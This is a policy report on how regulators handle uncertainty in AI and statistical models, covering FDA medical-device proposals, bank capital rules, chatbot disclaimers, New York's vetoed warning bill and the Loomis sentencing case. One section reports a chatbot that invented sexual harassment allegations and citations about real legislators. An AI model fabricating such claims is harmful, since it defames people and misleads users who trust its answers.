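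### Generative AI and the limits of competence

IDx-DR can produce only a few outcomes, so testing each one is manageable, but a chatbot that gives medical advice can produce almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency doubts that tests built for software with fixed outputs will suit these devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

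The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through directing someone towards an action and acting under supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, lists some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without supervision ranks below starting stroke treatment without supervision.

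A general notice does not help a provider much. According to Innolitics, the FDA still treats an instruction as an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. Software for patients may also count as riskier than software for doctors, because patients are less able to check the output.

The harm axis resembles the severity of an error in Chow's rule, which requires more confidence to answer when errors are worse. But the FDA would use the axes to decide how much evidence a provider needs, and the paper does not translate them into confidence thresholds. Covington points out that it also doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

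The evidence would come from what the paper calls a competency-based assessment, modelled on how medicine evaluates doctors. Examiners test a trainee's knowledge and judgement and then watch the trainee at work, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. For software, the FDA proposes tests in ten areas, followed where necessary by trials in more realistic settings. Depending on the risk, these trials could range from running the software on old patient records to a prospective clinical study.

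Three of the ten areas concern safety, and all three bear on uncertainty. Innolitics describes them as follows:

- **Recognising danger and escalating.** Testers would check how quickly the software escalates as a patient's condition develops, and whether it reassures people too readily. Escalating too often would count against it as well as too rarely.
- **Staying within scope.** The software should resist attempts to push it beyond its intended use. Refusing questions it ought to answer would also be a failure.
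- **Calibration, uncertainty and deferral.** False confidence about contested or outdated medical information would be a safety failure.

The test would include how the software handles its own uncertainty. This goes well beyond the 2025 draft, which mostly treats uncertainty as information for a manual or a reviewer. Scoring both kinds of mistake also makes sense, because a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department never misses a heart attack but is useless to patients and burdens the hospital.

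At an earlier meeting on generative AI, the FDA's outside advisers listed uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model among the things providers should submit, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Under the discussion paper, testing would also cover what the software does in a conversation, where a model with good internal estimates can still give answers that sound too certain.

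UpDoc, a device already on the market, is an example of a more cautious design. It uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision, and the FDA cleared it in December 2025. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens. The model therefore has less opportunity to cause harm, even if nobody can measure its uncertainty well.

### More uncertainty before approval, more monitoring after

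The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring once it is on sale. This uncertainty is about the whole device, not a single output. Monitoring could mean repeating the original tests periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and tracking changes in performance over time.

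Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also points out that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The first argument is a good one for software whose underlying model may change without the device maker's involvement. The consultancy has an interest in the outcome, though, and its author proposed much the same trade to the FDA in 2024.

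The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence comes in. If a device made one serious error in every 1,000 conversations and had 10,000 conversations a month, patients would suffer about ten serious errors a month. If clinicians reviewed a random 500 of those conversations, there is roughly a 61% chance that they would see none of the errors. They could catch more by concentrating on conversations where the software's confidence scores were low, if those scores were accurate. Complaints and injury reports would also catch some errors, but only after the fact.

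The FDA's record suggests that it may hesitate to rely on data collected after approval. *Regulating a Moving Target*, written by lawyers for FDA Law Blog, notes that existing guidance already allows such data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in their experience the agency has been reluctant to use it.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Some legal experts also have doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

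### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is already testing a form of oversight that lightens over time. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

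The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. In the FDA's terms, it acts with a lot of independence where the consequences are probably modest.

The schedule is simple to enforce because anyone can count patients and the provider can't reduce the checks by inflating its confidence scores. It should also catch common errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the physician would have a 63% chance of catching at least one error in the first 100 patients and more than a 99% chance by the 500th, assuming they recognised the errors they saw.

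But the amount of review depends on how many patients came before, not on how difficult the current case is. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, including the most routine ones. If patient 501 has an unusual rash that the system mistakes for acne, her prescription is no more likely to be sampled for a physician's review than any other that week.

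## What bank model rules require

Finance has the longest record of rules about uncertain models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, 21 years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value what they own and to work out how much capital they need. Capital, the money shareholders have put into a bank or left in it, absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank whose models underestimate its losses may hold too little capital and fail.

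Banks can also act on uncertainty in a way the medical systems cannot, by using an uncertain estimate and holding more capital in case it is wrong.

### The 2011 guidance in the United States

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered any method that turned data into a quantitative estimate, from a credit score to the price of a derivative. The agencies assumed that every model was somewhat wrong. A bank should be able to show that it understood and had accounted for the uncertainty, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter to banks in its district.

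The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes how a bank can understand and account for the uncertainty in a model's output. To understand it, the bank can put a confidence interval around an estimate or report a range instead of a single figure. If it can't quantify the uncertainty, it can assess it qualitatively. To account for it, the bank can make the model's inputs or calculations more pessimistic, adjust the output by judgement, give the output less weight, or use the model only alongside another one. It can also hold extra capital.

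Suppose a model predicts losses of $10 million on a set of car loans, with a plausible range of $8 million to $14 million. The guidance let the bank choose whether to plan for $14 million, check the $10 million estimate against a second model, or keep that estimate and set aside capital for the other $4 million.

The agencies were wary of conservatism, meaning deliberate pessimism in a model or its output. They called it useful but "not an excuse to avoid improving models". They also pointed out that a figure can look conservative without being so. If a bank has misjudged the range of possible losses, a number near the top of that range may still be too low. A cautious assumption may also stop being cautious from one year to the next. And people who know that a model's output is deliberately pessimistic tend to discount it, which defeats the purpose. A bank that claimed to be conservative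 therefore had to define and measure its conservatism and tell the model's users about it.

Much of the guidance was about who should check the models. The agencies wanted "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to find faults, no stake in the result and enough authority to get changes made. They didn't think a model's own users could do this alone, since users rarely object to an error that favours them.

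Banks also had to track overrides, cases where staff ignored or changed a model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were often a sign that the model needed revision. A hospital could test mammogram software the same way by tracking when radiologists overrule it.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

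The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has much less on uncertainty. It contains the word once, in a warning that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and it does not mention conservatism.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Understand it and show that the bank accounts for it | One passing mention |
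| Conservative adjustments | Often prudent, if the bank can substantiate them | No mention |
| Reviews of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

Some of the old responses remain in a weaker form. Users "benefit from" understanding a model's limitations and supplementing its output with other analysis. A bank that has to use a model before validating it should consider limiting that use. If a model stops performing as expected, the bank may need to adjust the output or rebuild the model.

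But these adjustments apply only when a model's performance gets worse, whereas under SR 11-7 banks were supposed to account for uncertainty in models that were working normally. For example, a model for a new type of loan might be built on three years of data from a strong economy. Its predictions may have been right so far, but its error range may still be very wide. The 2011 guidance gave the bank a direct reason to act on that range, while the 2026 guidance gives it only a general reminder about limitations.

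SR 26-2 is also easier to ignore. The agencies say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". But according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner would therefore have to argue that a bank's handling of uncertainty was unsafe, and could no longer just point out that it departed from the guidance.

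A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it relies on many models or complex ones.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), saying both are new and changing quickly. A conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications is still covered. The bank has to decide through its own risk management what controls to put on an excluded system, such as a generative AI chatbot that explains a loan to the applicant.

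The lighter approach has a reasonable case. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, says the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. If every model needs extensive evidence, a bank may keep using a worse method that needs none. This is a good reason to exempt simple or unimportant models, but a weaker reason to drop the advice on uncertainty, which a bank could often follow by reporting a range next to an estimate.

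Some politicians want stricter oversight. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the banking agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Her complaint was about supervision in general and the risks that AI creates for it.

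### AI outside the guidance

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. It was still a plan in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a request would only gather views and would not create any duties.

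On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners to evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. It mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. None of its sixteen components is named after uncertainty or confidence.

One component is human review, which can mean approving an output before the bank uses it or watching the system with the power to step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the amount of review may depend on the potential consequences, how independently the system acts, how easily the bank can reverse a mistake and how many cases there are. For example, an agent that refunds $10 fees might act alone, while one that sends $1 million payments might need approval, even if both are equally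 confident.

The framework also covers monitoring, including thresholds for passing problems up to managers. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may look for rare but harmful events as well as average performance. That matters for a system that makes one disastrous payment among thousands of good ones. But the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, and its suggestions mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

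### The margin of conservatism in the EU

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to quantify uncertainty and act on it. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can calculate its required capital from its own estimates of how many borrowers will default. Article 179 then requires it to add a margin of conservatism to those estimates to allow for error. The margin has to reflect the expected range of errors, so it is larger when the data or methods are worse.

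Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (2017) explain how to build the margin. The bank first corrects any error whose direction it knows, such as a gap in its records that hides some defaults. It then adds one margin for the uncertainty left after those corrections, another for changes in its lending standards or the market, and a third for ordinary statistical error. It must also plan to fix the flaws within a reasonable time, which addresses the American worry that conservatism becomes an excuse.

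Here is an example with invented numbers. Two banks each estimate that 2% of their mortgage borrowers default in a year. Bank A has records on 10,000 borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted. Bank B has records on 1,000, of whom 20 defaulted. To allow for statistical error, both decide to use the upper end of a one-sided 90% confidence interval. The margin for n borrowers is then roughly

1.28 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / n).

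This comes to about 0.2 percentage points for Bank A and 0.6 for Bank B, so they use default rates of 2.2% and 2.6%. (Article 179 doesn't prescribe 90% here. A bank has to justify its own method.)

The regulation's formula then estimates the default rate in a very bad year, one so bad that only one year in 1,000 should be worse. If p is the ordinary default rate, the formula for mortgages is

D = N[(G(p) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85],

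where N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The 0.15 reflects how far borrowers' fortunes move together, since a recession hits many of them at once. Required capital is the difference between D and p, multiplied by the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. Assume that this share is 20% and that both banks have lent €100 million.

| | No margin | Bank A (10,000 records) | Bank B (1,000 records) |
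|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate used | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Default rate in a very bad year | 17.63% | 18.77% | 20.91% |
| Required capital | €3.13 million | €3.31 million | €3.66 million |

Bank A needs about 6% more capital than its raw estimate implies, and Bank B about 17% more. The AI Act imposes no comparable extra requirement on a provider that tests its system on fewer cases.

Bank B can still make every loan. If shareholders' money costs it 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra €0.53 million costs about €53,000 a year. Spread over €100 million of mortgages, that adds around 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate. The bank also has a reason to collect better data, because that would reduce the charge.

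The calculation covers only chance variation, though. If all of Bank B's records came from an economic boom and the true long-run default rate is 4%, it should hold €4.68 million, but it holds only €3.66 million. The American agencies warned in 2011 that choosing a cautious point in a range doesn't make an estimate cautious if the range itself is wrong. The other parts of the margin are supposed to cover this kind of error, but their size depends much more on judgement. A bank also has an interest in keeping its margin small, and some studies have found that banks understate risk in their own models.

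### Prudent valuation

EU rules on prudent valuation deal with a different uncertainty, about what a bank's assets are worth. A share that trades all day has a clear price, but a complicated bond might not have traded for months. Under the rules, which the EU adopted in October 2015, the bank has to find a price that it is 90% confident it could get or beat if it sold the asset. It subtracts the difference between this price and the value in its accounts from its highest-quality capital.

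Suppose a bank's accounts value a bond at €97 million, but the bank is 90% confident of getting at least €95 million. It deducts €2 million, before any allowance for spreading risk across many assets. If the market dries up and the amount it is 90% confident of getting falls to €90 million, the deduction rises to €7 million, even if the accounts still value the bond at €97 million.

A bank always gives a figure, choosing one low enough for it to be 90% confident, so greater uncertainty makes the figure less favourable to the bank. A system with a 90% abstention threshold would instead give no answer when its confidence fell below 90%.

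If the bank has too little data for a statistical calculation, it can use expert judgement to reach an equivalent level of certainty. For assets it cannot value under the main approach, a fallback formula deducts all unrealised profit and part of the remaining value. Not knowing how uncertain a value is can therefore be expensive for the bank. An AI rule could similarly treat a provider that reports no error range as if its range were very wide.

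### The Bank of England's principles

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Under its five principles, these banks should identify their models and rank them by risk, govern them properly, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently, and limit the risk that remains.

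SS1/23 deals with uncertainty mainly in its last principle. If a model doesn't adequately capture a risk or an uncertainty, the bank should consider adjusting the model's output. It should document the reason, review the adjustment regularly and work on the underlying fault. SS1/23 sets no percentage for the adjustment, so it is closer to SR 11-7 than to the EU's rules. It does require a named senior manager to take responsibility for how the bank manages model risk, so supervisors know whom to ask.

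The British definition of a model also includes qualitative outputs, so a chatbot's written answer could fall within it. SR 11-7 covered only quantitative outputs, and SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

### Why banks can work with these duties

Banks find out fairly soon whether many of their estimates were right. A borrower either defaults within the year or doesn't, and a trading desk knows its losses every evening. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to back-test their models, which means comparing forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to build the model.

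The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, had already introduced a penalty for poor results in 1996. A bank using its own trading model had to estimate the daily loss it would exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250. There was no penalty if losses exceeded the estimate on four days or fewer. At five days, the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement could rise, and at ten it rose from 3 to 4. A correct model still has about an 11% chance of failing this test with five or more such days, and a model whose estimate is exceeded on 3% of days has about a 13% chance of passing with four or fewer.

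Other estimates are harder to check. Nobody can back-test a one-in-1,000-year default rate with a few decades of data. A bank also doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, like the clinic that never follows up the women it sends home. Many AI systems get even less feedback. A cancer that the software missed may not be found for years, and a chatbot's provider may never hear about a wrong answer.

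Close supervision helps too. The OCC stations examiners at the largest American banks, and European supervisors must approve a bank's internal models before it can use them to calculate capital requirements. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of such models. Capital requirements are based on risk-weighted assets, and the corrections it required raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with these models by about 12%. Banks had already added their own margins, so a written duty alone was evidently not enough. Few hospitals, schools or employers have anyone who could check an AI provider's error range this way.

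A capital charge also works because the harm is mostly financial and can be pooled across loans. If a bank underestimates losses on some loans and overestimates them on others, the errors partly cancel out, and capital covers the rest. The same approach could suit AI that prices insurance or estimates repair bills. It would do little for the 52-year-old woman in the Dutch study, whose cancer the system would have missed. Extra capital could pay her compensation, but finding the tumour earlier would have required another look at her mammogram.

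## The case for requiring disclosure

Supporters of compulsory disclosure point out that providers know more than users about how reliable an AI system is. The provider has run its system on thousands of test cases and has a fair idea of how often it fails, and on what kinds of question. A bank supervisor can ask to see how often a model has been wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash sees only the answer. Users often can't judge that answer, since people tend to ask about things they don't know.

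A user who knows only that a system sometimes fails can't tell which answers to check. The calibrated system from the earlier example gets 84 of its 1,000 answers wrong, including 40 of the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. Imagine a user who has time to check 100 answers and would recognise any error among them. If she has only a general notice or a declared accuracy of 91.6%, she has to pick answers at random and catches about 8 errors. If she has confidence scores, she can check the 100 lowest-scoring answers and catch about 40.

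The fullest academic version of the argument is *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, a review by Umang Bhatt and colleagues. They think transparency research has focused too much on explaining why a model gave a particular output. An explanation doesn't necessarily show whether the output is right, since software can highlight the patch of a mammogram that led to its result and still be wrong about the patch. Without an uncertainty estimate, they argue, a doctor may trust the bad outputs too much and the good ones too little.

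Bhatt and colleagues attach conditions to disclosure, though. Uncalibrated estimates give people false information, and even sound estimates can do harm if they are badly presented. In their example, a tool predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer and shows a 95% interval around each prediction. Many healthy patients' intervals stretch into early-stage cancer, so doctors conclude that the tool is too vague to be useful and override it every time. A narrower interval covering the middle half of the probability might have served doctors better, but a law that simply required a 95% interval would have mandated the wider one.

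The review encourages researchers and practitioners to disclose uncertainty. The argument for a legal duty depends more on competition. Two medical chatbots might each be right 90% of the time, while one marks a quarter of its answers as doubtful and the other marks none. Someone who tries both for a week will notice this difference, but may never find out that they make equally many mistakes. A provider that discloses alone therefore risks losing customers to a rival whose product sounds more certain. Requiring every provider to disclose would remove most of that risk. The argument is weaker for hospitals and other buyers that can test a product before paying for it.

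### Disclaimers in medical answers

If competition rewards sounding sure, voluntary warnings should fade over time. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for this decline in chatbots' medical answers. They put 500 questions that patients often search for to models released between 2022 and 2025, and gave models that accept images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs. They submitted each question and image three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated the model's own limits, for example that it was an AI and not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the patient to see a doctor wasn't enough.

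| Year of model release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The trend is less clear than it looks from the headline figures. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication. The 1.05% for images is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average over the four models would be about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers fell by half rather than disappeared.

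The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces, where a notice fixed under the text box in a chatbot's app would not have appeared.

Other studies report very different numbers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a broader definition and found a disclaimer or advice to see a professional in 99% of answers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, compared with the 1–2% that Sharma and colleagues reported for late-2024 versions on chest X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested newer models on low back pain, found disclaimers in 207 of 250 text answers but only 14 of 50 answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers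 in all of their text answers and none of their answers about images.

The claim that "voluntary disclosure fades" is therefore too strong. Whether a patient sees a warning seems to depend on the model, the format and possibly the wording of the question, and the patient can't know when a warning is missing. That is still a decent argument for a rule, though it differs from the argument about competition. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory in every medical answer.

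### New York's one-sentence bill

In 2026, New York came close to requiring a general notice on nearly all generative AI. A chatbot's false claims about state legislators prompted the bill. According to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024), reporters typed the names of more than a dozen state legislators into Meta's chatbot, followed by the words "sexual harassment". The chatbot made up allegations, investigations and punishments for most of them, and also invented a state senator. The real legislators included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who led the committees responsible for AI bills.

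When reporters asked a plain question, such as whether a named person had been accused of harassment, the chatbot often answered correctly that it could find nothing. Answers that change with the phrasing are a common sign of uncertainty, so a system that measured its own uncertainty might have flagged the false stories. But those stories also resembled one another, which could have made them look more reliable than they were.

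The state attorney general wrote to Meta asking for an explanation. City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024) reported that her office got similar results, including citations to articles that didn't exist. Meta apologised and pointed out that it already told users that responses might be "inaccurate or inappropriate".

Gonzalez and Vanel then introduced a bill to make all chatbots carry nearly the same warning. Vanel's office had checked eight popular chatbots and found that only half gave consistent warnings, according to City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024). That inconsistency is a fair reason for a uniform rule. But the company whose chatbot caused the scandal said it had been giving the warning all along, and the chatbot still made things up.

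The first version of the bill, with penalties of up to $100,000, did not become law in 2024. The sponsors tried again the next year with a $25,000 penalty and a duty to "consistently apprise" users that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*. They later dropped "consistently" and "inappropriate" and cut the penalty to $1,000.

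The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), had one operative sentence, which required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, and each user who didn't get the notice counted as a separate violation. A company that left the notice off a product with 50,000 users could in theory have owed $50 million. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that users could not sue under the bill themselves.

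The Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 3411*, 2025). The Senate passed it on 9 March by 57 votes to 2, with no debate recorded in the transcript (New York State Senate, *Regular Session*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, objecting to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that she said ignored context and might raise constitutional problems (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She was particularly concerned about artistic content not meant to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her on it.

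### The objections

The best practical objection is that the bill covered every generative AI system regardless of risk, including image generators, creative writing tools and programs that only a company's own staff use. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from a New York business lobby, points out that accuracy means little for many of these systems. A picture of a dragon, for example, can't meaningfully be inaccurate. Warnings on such products would also teach people to see the notice as a formality, making it less useful on a chatbot that answers medical questions.

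The Business Council suggested copying a Colorado rule, which makes companies tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. That rule addresses a different problem, because most people who open ChatGPT know that it is an AI, but many don't know how far to trust it. An exemption for obvious AI would remove the notice from most of the products it was meant for. Limiting the duty to systems that providers offer as a source of factual information would fit the purpose better, although this limit would be hard to apply to general chatbots, which write both tax advice and poems.

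Industry groups also called the bill vague. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026), from a trade association for communications and technology firms, asks what counts as conspicuous, and whether an "instance" means a session or a single prompt. With penalties multiplied by the number of users, that matters a lot. CCIA also asks how a system that only speaks could "display" anything, and warns that people ignore warnings they see too often. (Whether readers of a disclosure act on it is an empirical question with its own experiments.)

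Some of CCIA's complaints were out of date, however, because they concerned words that were not in the final bill. It feared that "consistently" might force a spoken warning before every response, and it criticised "inappropriate" as undefined.

Vanel said in 2024 that regulations would settle what the warnings should look like and how often they should appear, and that he expected no trouble with compliance. But the bill's final text didn't tell any agency to write such regulations. After the veto, he told Campbell he thought he had worked out language with the industry that was flexible enough for different platforms. He hopes for a compromise in 2027 and says his disagreement with the governor may be about "the how".

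He may be right about that. Alston & Bird list several other disclosure duties New York has recently enacted, including mental health warnings on social media and labels for AI-generated performers in advertisements. Another law requires shops that set personalised prices to state that "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Shoppers learn something about a specific price from that statement because it appears only on prices set that way, whereas the vetoed notice would have been the same on every answer.

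### Can a state compel the warning?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When a law dictates what someone must say, courts often require the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the narrowest available means, and few laws pass that test.

Businesses describing their own products get less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under that case's test, a state can compel a disclosure if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court stressed that the harm the disclosure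 is meant to prevent must be more than hypothetical, and that the disclosure must be no broader than reasonably necessary.

CCIA overstated the legal requirement when it told Governor Hochul that courts allow compulsory warnings only where the science is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that a lawyer disclose a fact about billing. A federal district court has also upheld New York's disclosure rule on personalised prices, though Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the decision was on appeal.

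A general notice does well on most of the test. "Outputs may be inaccurate" is true of every chatbot that answers factual questions, a line of text is hardly a burden, and the harm is real because people do act on false answers. But the requirement is too broad if it also covers products such as a tool for drawing dragons. There the notice corrects no misunderstanding, and a court might treat the product as artistic expression, to which the easier test wouldn't apply. Hochul's veto statement raised much the same concern. A bill limited to factual uses would be considerably safer.

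Opponents of other warning laws have argued more broadly that the state is taking over a company's platform to spread its own views. MediaPost's *Tech Group Fights Colorado Law Mandating Social Media Warnings* quotes the trade group NetChoice as saying that Colorado wants websites to tell users that the websites are harmful. That social media harms its users is a disputed judgement, unlike the fact that chatbots make mistakes. NetChoice's *Letter of Opposition to New York A3411-A*, on an earlier version of New York's bill, raises "major First Amendment concerns" mainly because the bill defined AI so broadly.

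A confidence score is well targeted because it singles out the answers most likely to mislead, but it is "purely factual" only if it is calibrated. If a chatbot shows 90% on answers that are right 70% of the time, a law requiring the score forces the provider to tell users something false. A provider could also object that the choice of scoring method is controversial, especially if the state prescribes one and the provider thinks another is better. Scoring every answer also costs more than printing a sentence.

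The state would have a stronger legal position if it let each provider choose its scoring method and then required it to publish how often answers at each score had been right. The provider would be reporting past test results, much as a carmaker reports fuel economy. No court appears to have ruled on compulsory confidence scores for AI, so we can only guess how a judge would treat them.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

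The compelled-speech problem mostly disappears when the state cautions its own officials. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis's pre-sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, which were high in every category, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process.

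The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but only with written cautions in the report. These have to explain that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
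- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The list of cautions has to change as evidence comes in. If someone validates COMPAS in Wisconsin, for instance, the report should drop that caution or explain the result.

This is far more informative than "may be inaccurate". A judge who reads that nobody has tested a program on local offenders has a specific, epistemic reason for doubt. But the cautions are the same for every defendant and contain no error rate. The court had figures before it, including those from a 2010 Californian study, which found that the general risk scale met the conventional standard for predictive accuracy but the violence scale didn't. The required cautions don't include this finding.

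The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits probably protect defendants more than the cautions do, because a judge can read a caution and still use the score as before.

Loomis lost anyway. His judge hadn't seen the full set of cautions but said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state supreme court accepted that. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand the program. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The case shows that the gap between what providers and users know about a risk score can extend even to a state's highest court.

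### Beyond a general notice

Most people who want stronger disclosure would agree with Hochul that one warning for everything is too crude. New York City's experience supports them. Its chatbot for advising businesses carried a notice that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot wrongly told users that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The notice was accurate, but nothing marked that answer as doubtful.

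Disclaimers that a model adds without being required to may be no better targeted. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested two models on ten invented eye emergencies. Across the cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that carried a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases is a very small sample, but the result suggests that patients shouldn't take a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer is safe.

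Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers that adapt to how serious the case is, how much harm could follow and how likely the user is to misread the answer. Bhatt and colleagues want calibrated estimates for each output, presented to suit the people using them, such as a doctor, a patient or a board reviewing decisions across many hospitals. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova want the EU to require something similar for general-purpose models.

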